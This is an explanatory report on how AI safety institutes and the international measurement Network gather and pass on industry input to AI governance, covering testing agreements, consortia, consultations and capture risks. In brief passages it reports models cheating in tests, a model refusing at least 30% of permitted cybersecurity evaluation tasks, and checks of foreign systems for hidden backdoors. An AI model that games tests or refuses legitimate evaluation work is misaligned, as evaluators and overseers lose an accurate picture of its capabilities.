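# How national AI safety institutes carry industry input into international AI governance

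## The institutes, the international processes and the kinds of industry input

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, study their risks and work on technical standards, usually without any power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The companies that build these systems hold much of the evidence needed for international rules and standards. The institutes act as intermediaries by collecting some of this evidence, selecting from it or reworking it, and taking it into international work.

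A test from late 2024 shows how input can pass from a company through the institutes into international guidance. OpenAI gave the US and UK institutes access to its o1 model before the public release, and the early version had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The institutes' joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how staff tried the tests on a "development set" of tasks, read the results by hand, repaired the prompts and then ran the full set. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of nine countries and the European Union, published similar advice for outside testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tuning the settings on one set of tasks, reporting results from another, and reading the transcripts.

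The lesson passed from one to the other through several documents. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out the British institute's working practice as a checklist. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can really do. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) then explained how to search test records for faults in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They work at the British institute, its American counterpart and several research organisations and universities, and none works at OpenAI. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the American side contributed lessons from its own cases of models cheating in tests. The Network's guidance refers readers to this later work, which draws on many tests, so o1 is one of several sources of the lesson.

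### What an institute can and cannot do

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the institutes' work into research, testing and guidance. Companies become involved through testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and pre-deployment testing is when an outside body runs such tests before the company releases the model. An institute needs the company's consent to test an unreleased model. It cannot order a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) to hand anything over, and it cannot stop a release.

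US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading their o1 test results as a sign that the system was safe or fit for release. They had tested a version without all the planned safeguards, for a limited period and in a few chosen domains.

The institutes differ a good deal in size and in whom they answer to. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published in 2024 by the Brussels think tank CFG, put the initial British funding at £100 million and the American institute's budget for 2024/25 at $10 million. The British body, now the AI Security Institute, sits in the science ministry. The American one sat in the standards agency NIST, where its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a mandate to help industry develop voluntary standards. Japan placed its institute in an agency for promoting information technology, and Singapore built on an existing research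 centre. CFG writes that all of the institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it".

The EU AI Office is the exception, because it sits in the Network beside the institutes and also enforces the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with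 access to source code.

CFG argued in 2024 that the AI Office was not really a safety institute. It said that a regulator might struggle to win companies' trust and that risk research might do better in a separate body. The concern about trust is stronger now that the Office can fine companies. An engineer who explains a model's weakness to the Office is telling the enforcement authority, whereas the British institute's staff are researchers. However, the Office can require companies to provide what other institutes can only request. The European Commission plays down the conflict, calling "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeping its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

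### The Network and its members

The institutes began to organise at the AI summit in Seoul, where governments released a statement of intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. The statement referred to making the institutes' work complementary and interoperable, but CSIS noted that it left the goals and mechanisms open. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement listed four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

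A year later, in December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, a change the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Network's stated purpose changed along with its name. In the 2024 mission statement, the aim was to understand risks and minimise harm; the 2025 announcement focuses on measuring capabilities and on the public trust that helps adoption. The Network has since published mostly on method, and its July 2026 guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It gives companies a forum for views on how to measure a model, but it is mostly not a forum for views on how much risk is acceptable.

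The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) counts the EU as one of "ten countries". The most recent membership list, dated July 2026, is in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) and matches the one from the launch.

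Germany and India are not on the membership lists that the Network or its members published in November 2024, December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026, although some reports include them. The mistake is easy to understand in Germany's case, because Germany signed the Seoul statement and CFG accordingly listed it, with Italy, among those that had joined the network agreement. In September 2024, however, the US government confirmed Kenya as the final member. Germany had no institute of its own at the time. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one. The German site Fame Systems (2026) dates the start of work to 31 August, after the latest membership list. The cooperation described in Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* is an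 agreement between the two governments. Until Germany becomes a member, it is represented in the Network through the EU.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where the Network planned to meet. Hosting a meeting does not confer membership.

### Where the input goes

Industry input can also reach international bodies other than the Network. CSIS named the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and the standards body ISO among those already working on AI, and pointed out that they all draw on the same small group of government staff with real expertise. An official who hears a company's argument while working with one body may well repeat it at another.

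| Process | Who decides | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Its ten members, by agreement among their technical bodies | No |
| SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, with one vote per country; a national mirror committee settles each country's position | Not by itself; a law or contract can make a standard compulsory |
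| AI summits | The governments attending, usually on the basis of the host's draft; companies decide on their own pledges | No; declarations and pledges are political promises |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | The G7 governments | No; companies follow its code of conduct voluntarily |
| OECD recommendations and reporting schemes | Member governments, by consensus | No legal force, though members expect one another to comply |
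| UN General Assembly and its AI bodies | Member states; the experts on the UN's scientific panel settle their own reports | Resolutions on AI do not; a treaty would bind the states that ratify it |

Almost every entry in the right-hand column is "no", but the work can still have consequences because vague texts depend on more precise ones. The G7 code of conduct calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without defining either word technically, and CSIS expected the institutes to fill that gap with shared definitions. It also expected the EU AI Office to draw on the Network's work, if it matured in time, when drafting the code of practice for frontier developers under the AI Act. Voluntary wording about testing could in this way become the standard for judging whether a developer has met a legal duty.

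Members also use the common text domestically. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, republishes the Network's guidance for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

Companies can reach several of these processes without going through an institute. Their employees sit on national mirror committees, and their executives sign pledges at summits. The Network is harder to reach directly, because its members are public bodies and companies attend its meetings as guests.

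### What companies supply

Industry input is anything a company supplies that can shape a governance text, and it comes in five kinds.

Technical evidence means facts about a model or how the company handles it, such as test results or descriptions of safeguards. Since 2025, providers of the most advanced models have given the EU AI Office information and discussed with it how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

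Access to models lets an institute produce its own evidence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow government evaluations before public release, and that it had already renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Access can also continue after a model's launch. OpenAI describes the British institute's attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse as a continuing collaboration that covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

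Draft wording is text that a company offers for adoption. NIST invited it by opening AI 800-2, its draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations, to public comment until 31 March 2026. The Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 more explicitly than on any other document, but it links to the initial public draft, which predates the comments. An edit that a company submitted as a comment would therefore have had to reach the guidance by another route.

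Stated preferences are what a company says it wants a government or an international body to do. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of a letter asking Congress to give the US institute a basis in law. CSIS reports that one of the reasons they gave was that other countries were setting up their own institutes.

Outsiders most easily overlook industry input that comes as money or staff time. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, developed new evaluations with the US institute through its research arm. Model builders could choose to use these evaluations and to share the results with institutes in other countries. A company that helps build an evaluation has some influence over what it measures, even if the company proposes no policy.

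The most important distinction for judging a process is between evidence and preference. Evidence is a claim that someone with the right access could check and find false, such as a company's statement that its model refuses nearly all dangerous requests. If the company wants a standard to leave out refusal rates, that is a preference, and officials have to weigh it as an interest, however technical it sounds. Industry input often combines the two in one sentence, such as "this test takes too long, so drop it." The institute can find out how long the test takes, but whether that is too long depends on what the test protects against.

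Evidence can also mislead by what it omits. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI staff reviewed 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks. One model failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly repeating that it could not comply. Its score alone would have suggested a lack of skill, and only the transcripts showed the refusals. If a company shares an accurate score without the transcripts, nobody else can tell whether the model lacked skill or refused the tasks.

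Testing methods are open to dispute for a similar reason. The Network's first joint test, whose lessons NIST published, found that small differences, such as the exact version of a benchmark or a model, can have a large effect on results. Advice about method can therefore favour one company over another while looking purely technical, and readers cannot always tell from the public record whether it has. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists questions that came up between Network members and the AI industry in San Diego, including how flexible a template for test reports should be, but attributes no position to any named company or institute.

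Input of any kind can pass through six steps, and they leave very different amounts for an outsider to see.

| Step | What happens | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | An institute takes in evidence, access, wording, views or help | That an agreement or call for comments exists; seldom the agreement's full terms |
| Tested | Staff check the company's claims or run their own evaluations | A public report for some models, as with o1 |
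| Reworked | Staff turn findings into methods or draft text, sometimes with the company's name removed | Method papers and blog posts |
| Agreed | Governments or national bodies settle a common text | The final text; rarely who proposed which line |
| Carried onward | A member or a company takes the text into a standards committee, a summit or another body | National publications; most committee papers stay closed |
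| Checked | Somebody compares the input with the result | Whatever the earlier steps left on record |

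## Why companies use the institutes and why the institutes carry their views

Outside the EU, companies choose whether to give institutes access to their models, and institutes can ignore what companies want in a standard. Both take part because each has something the other lacks.

Bouwen (2001) calls the information that companies bring to such an exchange "access goods". The paper, *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union*, sought to explain why some business interests reach the European Commission, the Parliament and the Council more easily than others. Bouwen argues that policymakers need certain information to do their work and give access to those who can supply it. The published version, Bouwen (2002), sorts this information into expert knowledge, information about what an industry wants across Europe, and information about what it wants in one country. The Commission most needs expert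 knowledge because it drafts the laws, and large firms are best at supplying it.

An AI safety institute is in much the same position as the Commission, because it drafts technical texts but knows too little about the newest models. The theory also explains how bias can arise without bad faith. A developer with an unreleased model can offer an institute something that nobody else has. A hospital that will later rely on the model may have more at stake, but it has little to offer the institute. An institute that takes the best evidence it can get will therefore hear mostly from a handful of companies.

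### What companies get out of it

A company that sells the same model in many countries would prefer to test it once rather than separately for each country. When Canada consulted on its national AI strategy in October 2025, the American trade association CCIA (2025) urged the government to build on international standards and warned against "Canada-specific" rules. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, published in June 2026, argues for a network of national institutions that share methods and "recognize trusted evidence". Japan and Canada might then also accept an evaluation by the British institute.

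Common tests need common definitions, which governments have not yet agreed on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares bills in US states with approaches abroad and finds disagreement over key definitions and scope, seemingly small details that have often held up legislation. One example is the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, while California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore exceeds only the EU threshold.

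A company just above such a line may gain more from moving it than from softening any single duty behind it. Influence over definitions is therefore valuable, and it is hard to police because companies usually argue for moving a line by presenting evidence. If a developer presents evidence that the size of a training run is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, the finding may be correct and may also save the developer a lot of money. The institute can check the finding, but it should also ask which side of the new line the developer's own models would be on.

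Working with an institute also gives a company early warning of possible rules. Engineers who help repair a cybersecurity test learn which AI abilities worry the government and how it plans to measure them, possibly years before any rule refers to them. A competitor without a testing agreement has to wait until the method is published.

The last benefit is credibility. OpenAI's June statement says that the company's testing partnerships with CAISI and UK AISI led to concrete improvements in its systems. A foreign ministry is likely to give more weight to a government's test than to a company's own, even if the government draws no conclusion about whether the model is safe, as with o1.

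### What institutes and governments get out of it

The first thing the institutes get from companies is access to models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) studied the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that evaluations were central to their work. An institute that has access only to released models finds problems after the public has started using the models.

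The institutes also depend on companies for expertise. In 2024 the American institute had around a dozen staff. It and the British institute had hired some of the best-known researchers in the field, but a dozen people cannot keep up with several frontier developers unless the developers explain their work to them. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and it planned to use other institutes' evaluations. Much of the industry evidence that reaches such an institute is second-hand and has already been selected by British or American staff.

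Institutes also want others to adopt their methods, because they cannot give orders and have influence only through adoption. A method that developers already use is easier to promote at an international meeting than a better one that nobody uses. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considers the institutes well placed for standards work because they combine technical staff and international contacts with a government's power to bring people together. Wanting their methods adopted also gives institutes a reason to favour ones that companies find convenient.

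Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal built a general model of such go-betweens in 2017. In it, a regulator makes rules, a target has to follow them, and an intermediary stands between the two. Auditors and certifiers are typical intermediaries, and they mostly help the regulator reach the target. The institutes also carry information from the target to the people who write the rules. Like any intermediary in the model, an institute has interests of its own, and a target that cannot win over the regulator may still win over the institute.

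Governments also want to help their own firms. A testing method that a country's developers already use costs that country little and may be expensive for foreign competitors. Companies appeal to this motive. In October 2025 the American industry association TechNet (2025) sent the White House's science office a list of core recommendations on AI regulation, one of which was to "Combat International Overregulation". An institute official who carries such a request abroad is both passing on industry input and serving a national interest, and foreign counterparts may not be able to tell which came first.

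### Does it help that the institutes do not regulate?

Araujo and colleagues accept that institutes have to work closely with companies and that this creates a risk of capture, meaning a lasting shift in a public body's decisions towards the industry's interests. They argue that institutes should be transparent, keep to technical work and leave regulation to other agencies. An institute that does so can collaborate more easily with companies and advise the regulators on what it learns.

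This seems to assume that companies speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them, and that they gain little by winning over a body that cannot issue fines or licences.

Araujo and colleagues also report critics' objections that close ties with companies might weaken oversight, especially where it depends on voluntary commitments that came from the companies. Critics also argue that a comfortable voluntary relationship might reduce support for binding rules.

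The paper's account of a friendly relationship between companies and a body with no powers is also in tension with its claim that companies grant access partly because refusing risks stronger enforcement. That enforcement would have to come from other bodies, and access should shrink when the threat of it fades. The United States since 2025 offers a rough test. The federal government turned against new AI regulation, yet CAISI still signed new testing agreements in May 2026, so fear of federal rules was probably not the main reason companies agreed. However, state laws and the EU's AI Act kept some pressure on the same companies.

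The second assumption fails when guidance becomes law. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave companies a defence that depended in part on following NIST's risk management framework, which NIST had written as voluntary advice before the American institute existed. An institute's guidance could also gain legal force. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises two of the blueprint's proposals as a stronger CAISI and a federal law that adopts the content of state AI laws and then overrides them. If Congress adopted similar proposals, methods that developers had helped CAISI design could determine whether those developers were complying with the law.

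If a regulator or legislature adopted an institute's guidance as law, a company that shaped the guidance would have shaped the law too, in technical meetings without the safeguards of law-making, such as a published draft and a record of who asked for what. Companies would also become less candid once they learned that a remark to an institute can become a legal duty. The regulator or legislature that adopts the text can repair part of the damage by opening it to comment again. That works better if the institute has recorded each company's contribution from the start, because nobody can reconstruct it years later.

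The first assumption fails when the institute belongs to a regulator that can fine companies, as the EU AI Office does. Araujo and colleagues still think this combination might make rules technically sounder and make it easier for outside experts to contribute to them.

They also ask how information about models will flow when one institute only does research and another sits inside a regulator. A developer that explains a weakness to the British institute has to consider whether British staff might mention the weakness to the AI Office in Brussels, so having one regulator in the Network can make companies more guarded with every member. Araujo and colleagues suggest levels of membership as one possible model. Core members would see most of the information and accept limits on what they may do, while outer members would see less and keep more freedom. The AI Office would probably have to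 go without some information to keep its enforcement role.

Their argument is most convincing for early work on measurement methods, done with an institute that has clear rules on what it shares. It is much less reassuring about a text that is on its way to becoming law.

### CAISI as contact point and advocate

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released on 3 June, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The new centre was to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

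Most of CAISI's tasks are technical. It helps other parts of NIST write guidelines and assists industry with voluntary standards. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for possible hidden backdoors, and tracks the state of international competition in AI.

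The final task the U.S. Department of Commerce gives CAISI is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI is also supposed to work with a NIST laboratory to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

CAISI's mandate is easy to read as an advocate's. Suppose an American developer complains to CAISI that a testing duty planned in Europe is too expensive. CAISI has a standing instruction to resist burdensome foreign rules, and it also sits in the Network beside the EU AI Office, which enforces the most far-reaching of them. In that situation, no other member's testing method can be quite neutral. Tech Policy Press observed that serving as industry's main contact departed from the former institute's scientific mission, and that the new mission put more weight on national security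 and American competitiveness. A Canadian or French developer has no reason to expect the same help.

The case for a neutral intermediary starts from the other items on the list. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and the testing agreements and evaluations did continue. Carvao (2025) took a middle view the day after the announcement, writing that the administration had confirmed its commitment to standards and moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", in language Carvao found somewhat contradictory.

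Self-interest may also push CAISI towards neutrality. In its 2024 plan for global work on AI standards, NIST wrote that standards are most likely to be adopted when they rest on sound science and people see them as neutral. A standard that other countries see as an American trade measure will struggle to win approval in a committee where each country has one vote. Representing the national interest is also normal, since every government sends officials abroad to do that.

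Each reading is right about a different part of CAISI's job. Other institutes can rerun a test to check whether it measures what it is meant to measure, so CAISI can be a trustworthy intermediary on such questions. It is less trustworthy on how strict a foreign rule should be, because it has been instructed in advance which way to lean. Foreign officials would do well to ask CAISI for its methods and data, and to treat its opinions on regulatory burden as they would a trade association's. Companies can use CAISI effectively to convey an objection to a foreign law, but it is poorly placed to convince Europeans that the objection is disinterested.

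Recent events have weakened the case for neutrality, which depends on work that others can check. By November 2026 the US body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An institute that tests in private and reports to political staff may still do good science, but other countries have to trust its results without being able to check them.

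### Going direct or through an institute

Companies can use several routes at once, and the largest use nearly all of them. OpenAI does testing with the two institutes, and its June 2026 statement also lists the international standards committee SC 42, the AI consortium led by NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI, a coalition on the origin of digital content, and bodies that write internet and login standards. OpenAI helped found three of the organisations it names: the Frontier Model Forum, the Agentic AI Foundation and the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn standards into criteria for assessors. Few companies can afford to staff so many forums, and a start-up with one policy employee may have to rely on a trade association.

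Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on frontier safety and industry standards. Its members can use it to agree on a shared view before they approach a government. But its work is voluntary, and since 2026 three of its founders have wanted something stronger.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-class staff and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's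 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. As of early December 2026 they had announced no launch.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted a body under federal supervision, but this stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration. Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The comparison with FINRA is therefore loose, since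 FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the planned body has no such oversight.

According to Li, the Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the growing workload and wanted tests beyond those it already runs.

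The authority would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round, though the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. Three companies would therefore set the criteria that determine which of their competitors face tests. Companies seek this kind of influence over definitions from the institutes, but under this plan they would have it directly.

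The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the rival Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the guardrails. According to Li, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public worry, and that the organisation does not necessarily solve the problem.

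Competition law limits this route too. Rivals that agree on release dates, or on tests that others must pass, may be breaking antitrust rules, and the big developers have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead if they are suitably structured. Companies avoid much of this difficulty by going through an institute, because each can talk to it alone.

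| | Direct route, through a body the companies run | Institute route |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Potentially fast: about half a year from Hassabis's proposal to the planned launch, though writing standards would take longer | Slow: more than a year and a half from the o1 tests to the Network's guidance on similar points |
| Confidentiality | The company decides what to share, but its rivals are in the room | Rivals stay outside, but a government sees the model and may share findings with other governments |
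| Credibility | Low with outsiders, because those who pay also write the rules | Higher, as long as the institute publishes its work and is independent |
| Control of the text | High, though the founders have to agree with one another | Low: staff select and rework the input, and other governments must accept the result |

Working through an institute is slower and gives a company less control because other people can change the text. Their changes also make the result more influential abroad. A company that wants to settle a technical format quickly loses little by bypassing the institutes, but one that wants foreign governments to accept its test results will probably need an institute at some point.

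Confidentiality is harder to judge, because keeping a company's information private can make the institute less credible. Araujo and colleagues note that companies want less duplication between countries and protection for their trade secrets, and they suggest the Network as a place to work this out. Secrecy can extend well beyond trade secrets. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September. If a company says it passed a test under an unpublished framework, outsiders cannot tell how much that means.

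The routes also reinforce one another. A developer can agree on a position with its rivals in the Frontier Model Forum, present it to CAISI as evidence from testing, send an employee to argue for it in a standards committee, and ask its own government to promote it abroad. OpenAI took the last of these steps in September 2026, when it asked the US government to lead a push for global standards. An official in another country may then hear the same claim from four sources and mistake it for a consensus. The official should first check how many of the four did their own tests.

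## Collecting industry views at home through consortia and consultations

An institute has to learn industry's views before it can carry them abroad, and companies in one country often disagree. In the summer of 2026, American developers were so split over how the federal government should regulate frontier models that an official describing a single "American industry" position to a foreign colleague would have had to leave out most of their views. Gao (高, 2026) describes the camps in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI wanted a federal law to replace the state ones. Anthropic wanted compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something equally strong. Google proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which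 favour models that anyone can download, opposed early restrictions on the models themselves.

How much of the disagreement survives depends on choices the institute makes well before any international meeting.

### Whom to ask

An institute can consult a few frontier developers or invite every interested organisation. A small group gets to the technical details quickly because few companies have trained the most capable models. A wide invitation also reaches the firms that will run the tests, the customers who rely on the results, and competitors with a different business model. However, companies are reluctant to explain a model's weaknesses in front of 200 other organisations, so meetings that are too large produce generalities. An institute that consulted too few companies often finds out only after the text is finished, when those it left out discover duties that only the invited companies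 can meet.

In the United States, NIST announced a broad consortium around its AI safety institute in November 2023 and launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 members. According to NIST's launch announcement, these included companies that build or use AI, academics, government and industry researchers, and civil society organisations. Membership later passed 280. Members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

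In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and adoption, and called for new members. One of its aims is now to promote the use of American AI. The figure of 280 members is for the original consortium. Those members must sign an amended agreement to stay, so the current number may be quite different.

An organisation applying to join sends NIST a letter describing the role it would play and the expertise, products or data it would bring. NIST screens the applicant, then asks it to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a common American contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Foreign organisations may apply but individuals may not, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026). The agreement must name everyone who contributes, including those who help only informally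 or briefly. NIST therefore has a complete list of participants. Publishing it would help anyone checking the process later.

NIST expects members to contribute technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure, or space for meetings, and it selects them from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. Neither rule balances developers against users and critics. A consumer group with one technologist can join, but a large developer can send a team of engineers and a model to test.

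South Korea began with a much smaller group. Its institute opened in November 2024, when 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement to form a consortium around it, including Naver, Kakao, LG AI Research and the telecoms companies KT and SK Telecom. A group this size can have a real discussion, but it doesn't include the American and Chinese companies whose models Koreans also use, so the institute has to find another way to hear from them.

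Singapore gave much of this work to a separate body. Its technology and media regulator, IMDA, set up the non-profit AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop open-source testing tools with companies. The foundation started with more than 60 general members and seven premier members, which help set its direction: IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. By 2025 it had more than 200 members. Premier membership gives several American technology companies a say in the priorities of a body whose tools Singapore promotes abroad.

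### What to ask

Open questions suit an early stage, when the institute does not yet know what matters, but they let the respondents with the most staff set the agenda. A draft brings more usable answers because companies can propose changes to specific sentences, but respondents seldom question its assumptions. An institute can usually tell from the answers when it has chosen a question badly. If it asks only about burdens, it will get many letters about costs, and if it asks for data that only frontier developers have, it will hear only from them.

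Institutes usually ask both kinds of question through a public request for comment. In the United States, an agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its questions or draft and a deadline. Anyone can reply, and the agency normally posts the replies under the senders' names. The White House science office requested comments in early 2025 to prepare its AI Action Plan, and it received and published more than 10,000 responses. The American institute did the same on a smaller scale for its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, publishing a draft in July 2024 and a revised version with a summary of the main changes in January 2025. NIST also requested comments on AI 800-2, its draft on benchmark evaluations.

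Consortia and working groups mostly ask companies to contribute work. The NIST consortium has six task groups. One prepares early drafts of testing standards, another builds tools for assessing risks, and a third looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation. A fourth works with the intelligence research agency IARPA on weaknesses of generative AI, a fifth writes templates for documenting data and models, and the sixth shares findings on chemical and biological security. The third group may be the most valuable to a company that plans far ahead, because a gap it identifies can become the next research programme.

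By October 2026 NIST had rewritten its invitation to members. It now asks them to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence", and applicants can offer expertise in "Super Intelligence Governance". A company that tests hiring software for bias might reasonably conclude that NIST no longer wants its input, although the task groups announced in May include work on risk that would suit such a company well.

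The business demonstration working group at Japan's institute has subgroups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment, where companies can contribute what they know about particular products. Singapore went further in 2025 with a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Because the testers examined real applications, the AI Verify Foundation could learn from actual failures as well as from what companies said they wanted. Focusing on particular uses suits smaller firms and customers, who know their own sector better than any frontier developer does, but it produces much less information about the most capable models, whose makers are mostly in other countries.

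### What to keep confidential

Confidentiality encourages companies to speak openly but can damage the institute's credibility abroad. The institute is keeping too much secret if foreign colleagues ask for the reasons behind a proposal and its official can only answer that industry supports it. When companies start sending lawyers instead of engineers, that is a sign they need more confidentiality.

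NIST tells applicants to the consortium to leave proprietary information out of their letters and will not treat anything in them as proprietary. The consortium's research, however, takes place under cooperative agreements, and American law allows an agency to withhold commercially sensitive results of such research for up to five years. Only members receive the complete list of current activities.

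The consortium also restricts what its members may tell the public. The amended agreement gives them one approved paragraph about their participation, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they go beyond it. They may share NIST's announcements on social media, but they are supposed to send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance before publishing them.

Some restriction is justified, because companies would otherwise use their membership as advertising, and the approved paragraph states that NIST does not endorse commercial products. But the restriction covers all further public statements about the consortium. A civil society member whose objections a task group had ignored could not easily say so in public, and outsiders might take its silence for agreement. NIST could prevent misleading advertising with a much narrower rule.

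### Weighing the answers and publishing them

It makes more sense for an institute to separate evidence from preferences than to just count responses. Counting favours campaign groups that get thousands of supporters to send the same letter, and companies that also reply through their trade associations. Staff can check the evidence themselves. Where preferences conflict, for instance over whether a standard should cover downloadable models, the institute can refer the decision to ministers or report both positions abroad.

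Compromising at the midpoint is sometimes right, but it rewards exaggeration. Once companies notice that the institute always settles halfway between the two sides, they will inflate their next requests.

Publishing everything, with names, gives outsiders the most to check but makes companies cautious. A summary protects companies better, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it. For most purposes, an institute would do best to publish the submissions without their trade secrets and briefly explain each important change and why it was made. If it publishes too little, people will learn what happened mainly from journalists, leaks and lawsuits.

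### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union made these choices on a large scale when it prepared its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways.

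In the summer of 2024, the AI Office started with a questionnaire that drew about 430 responses. Drafting began in September, led by thirteen outside experts appointed by the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and universities joined four working groups and commented on three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline set in the Act.

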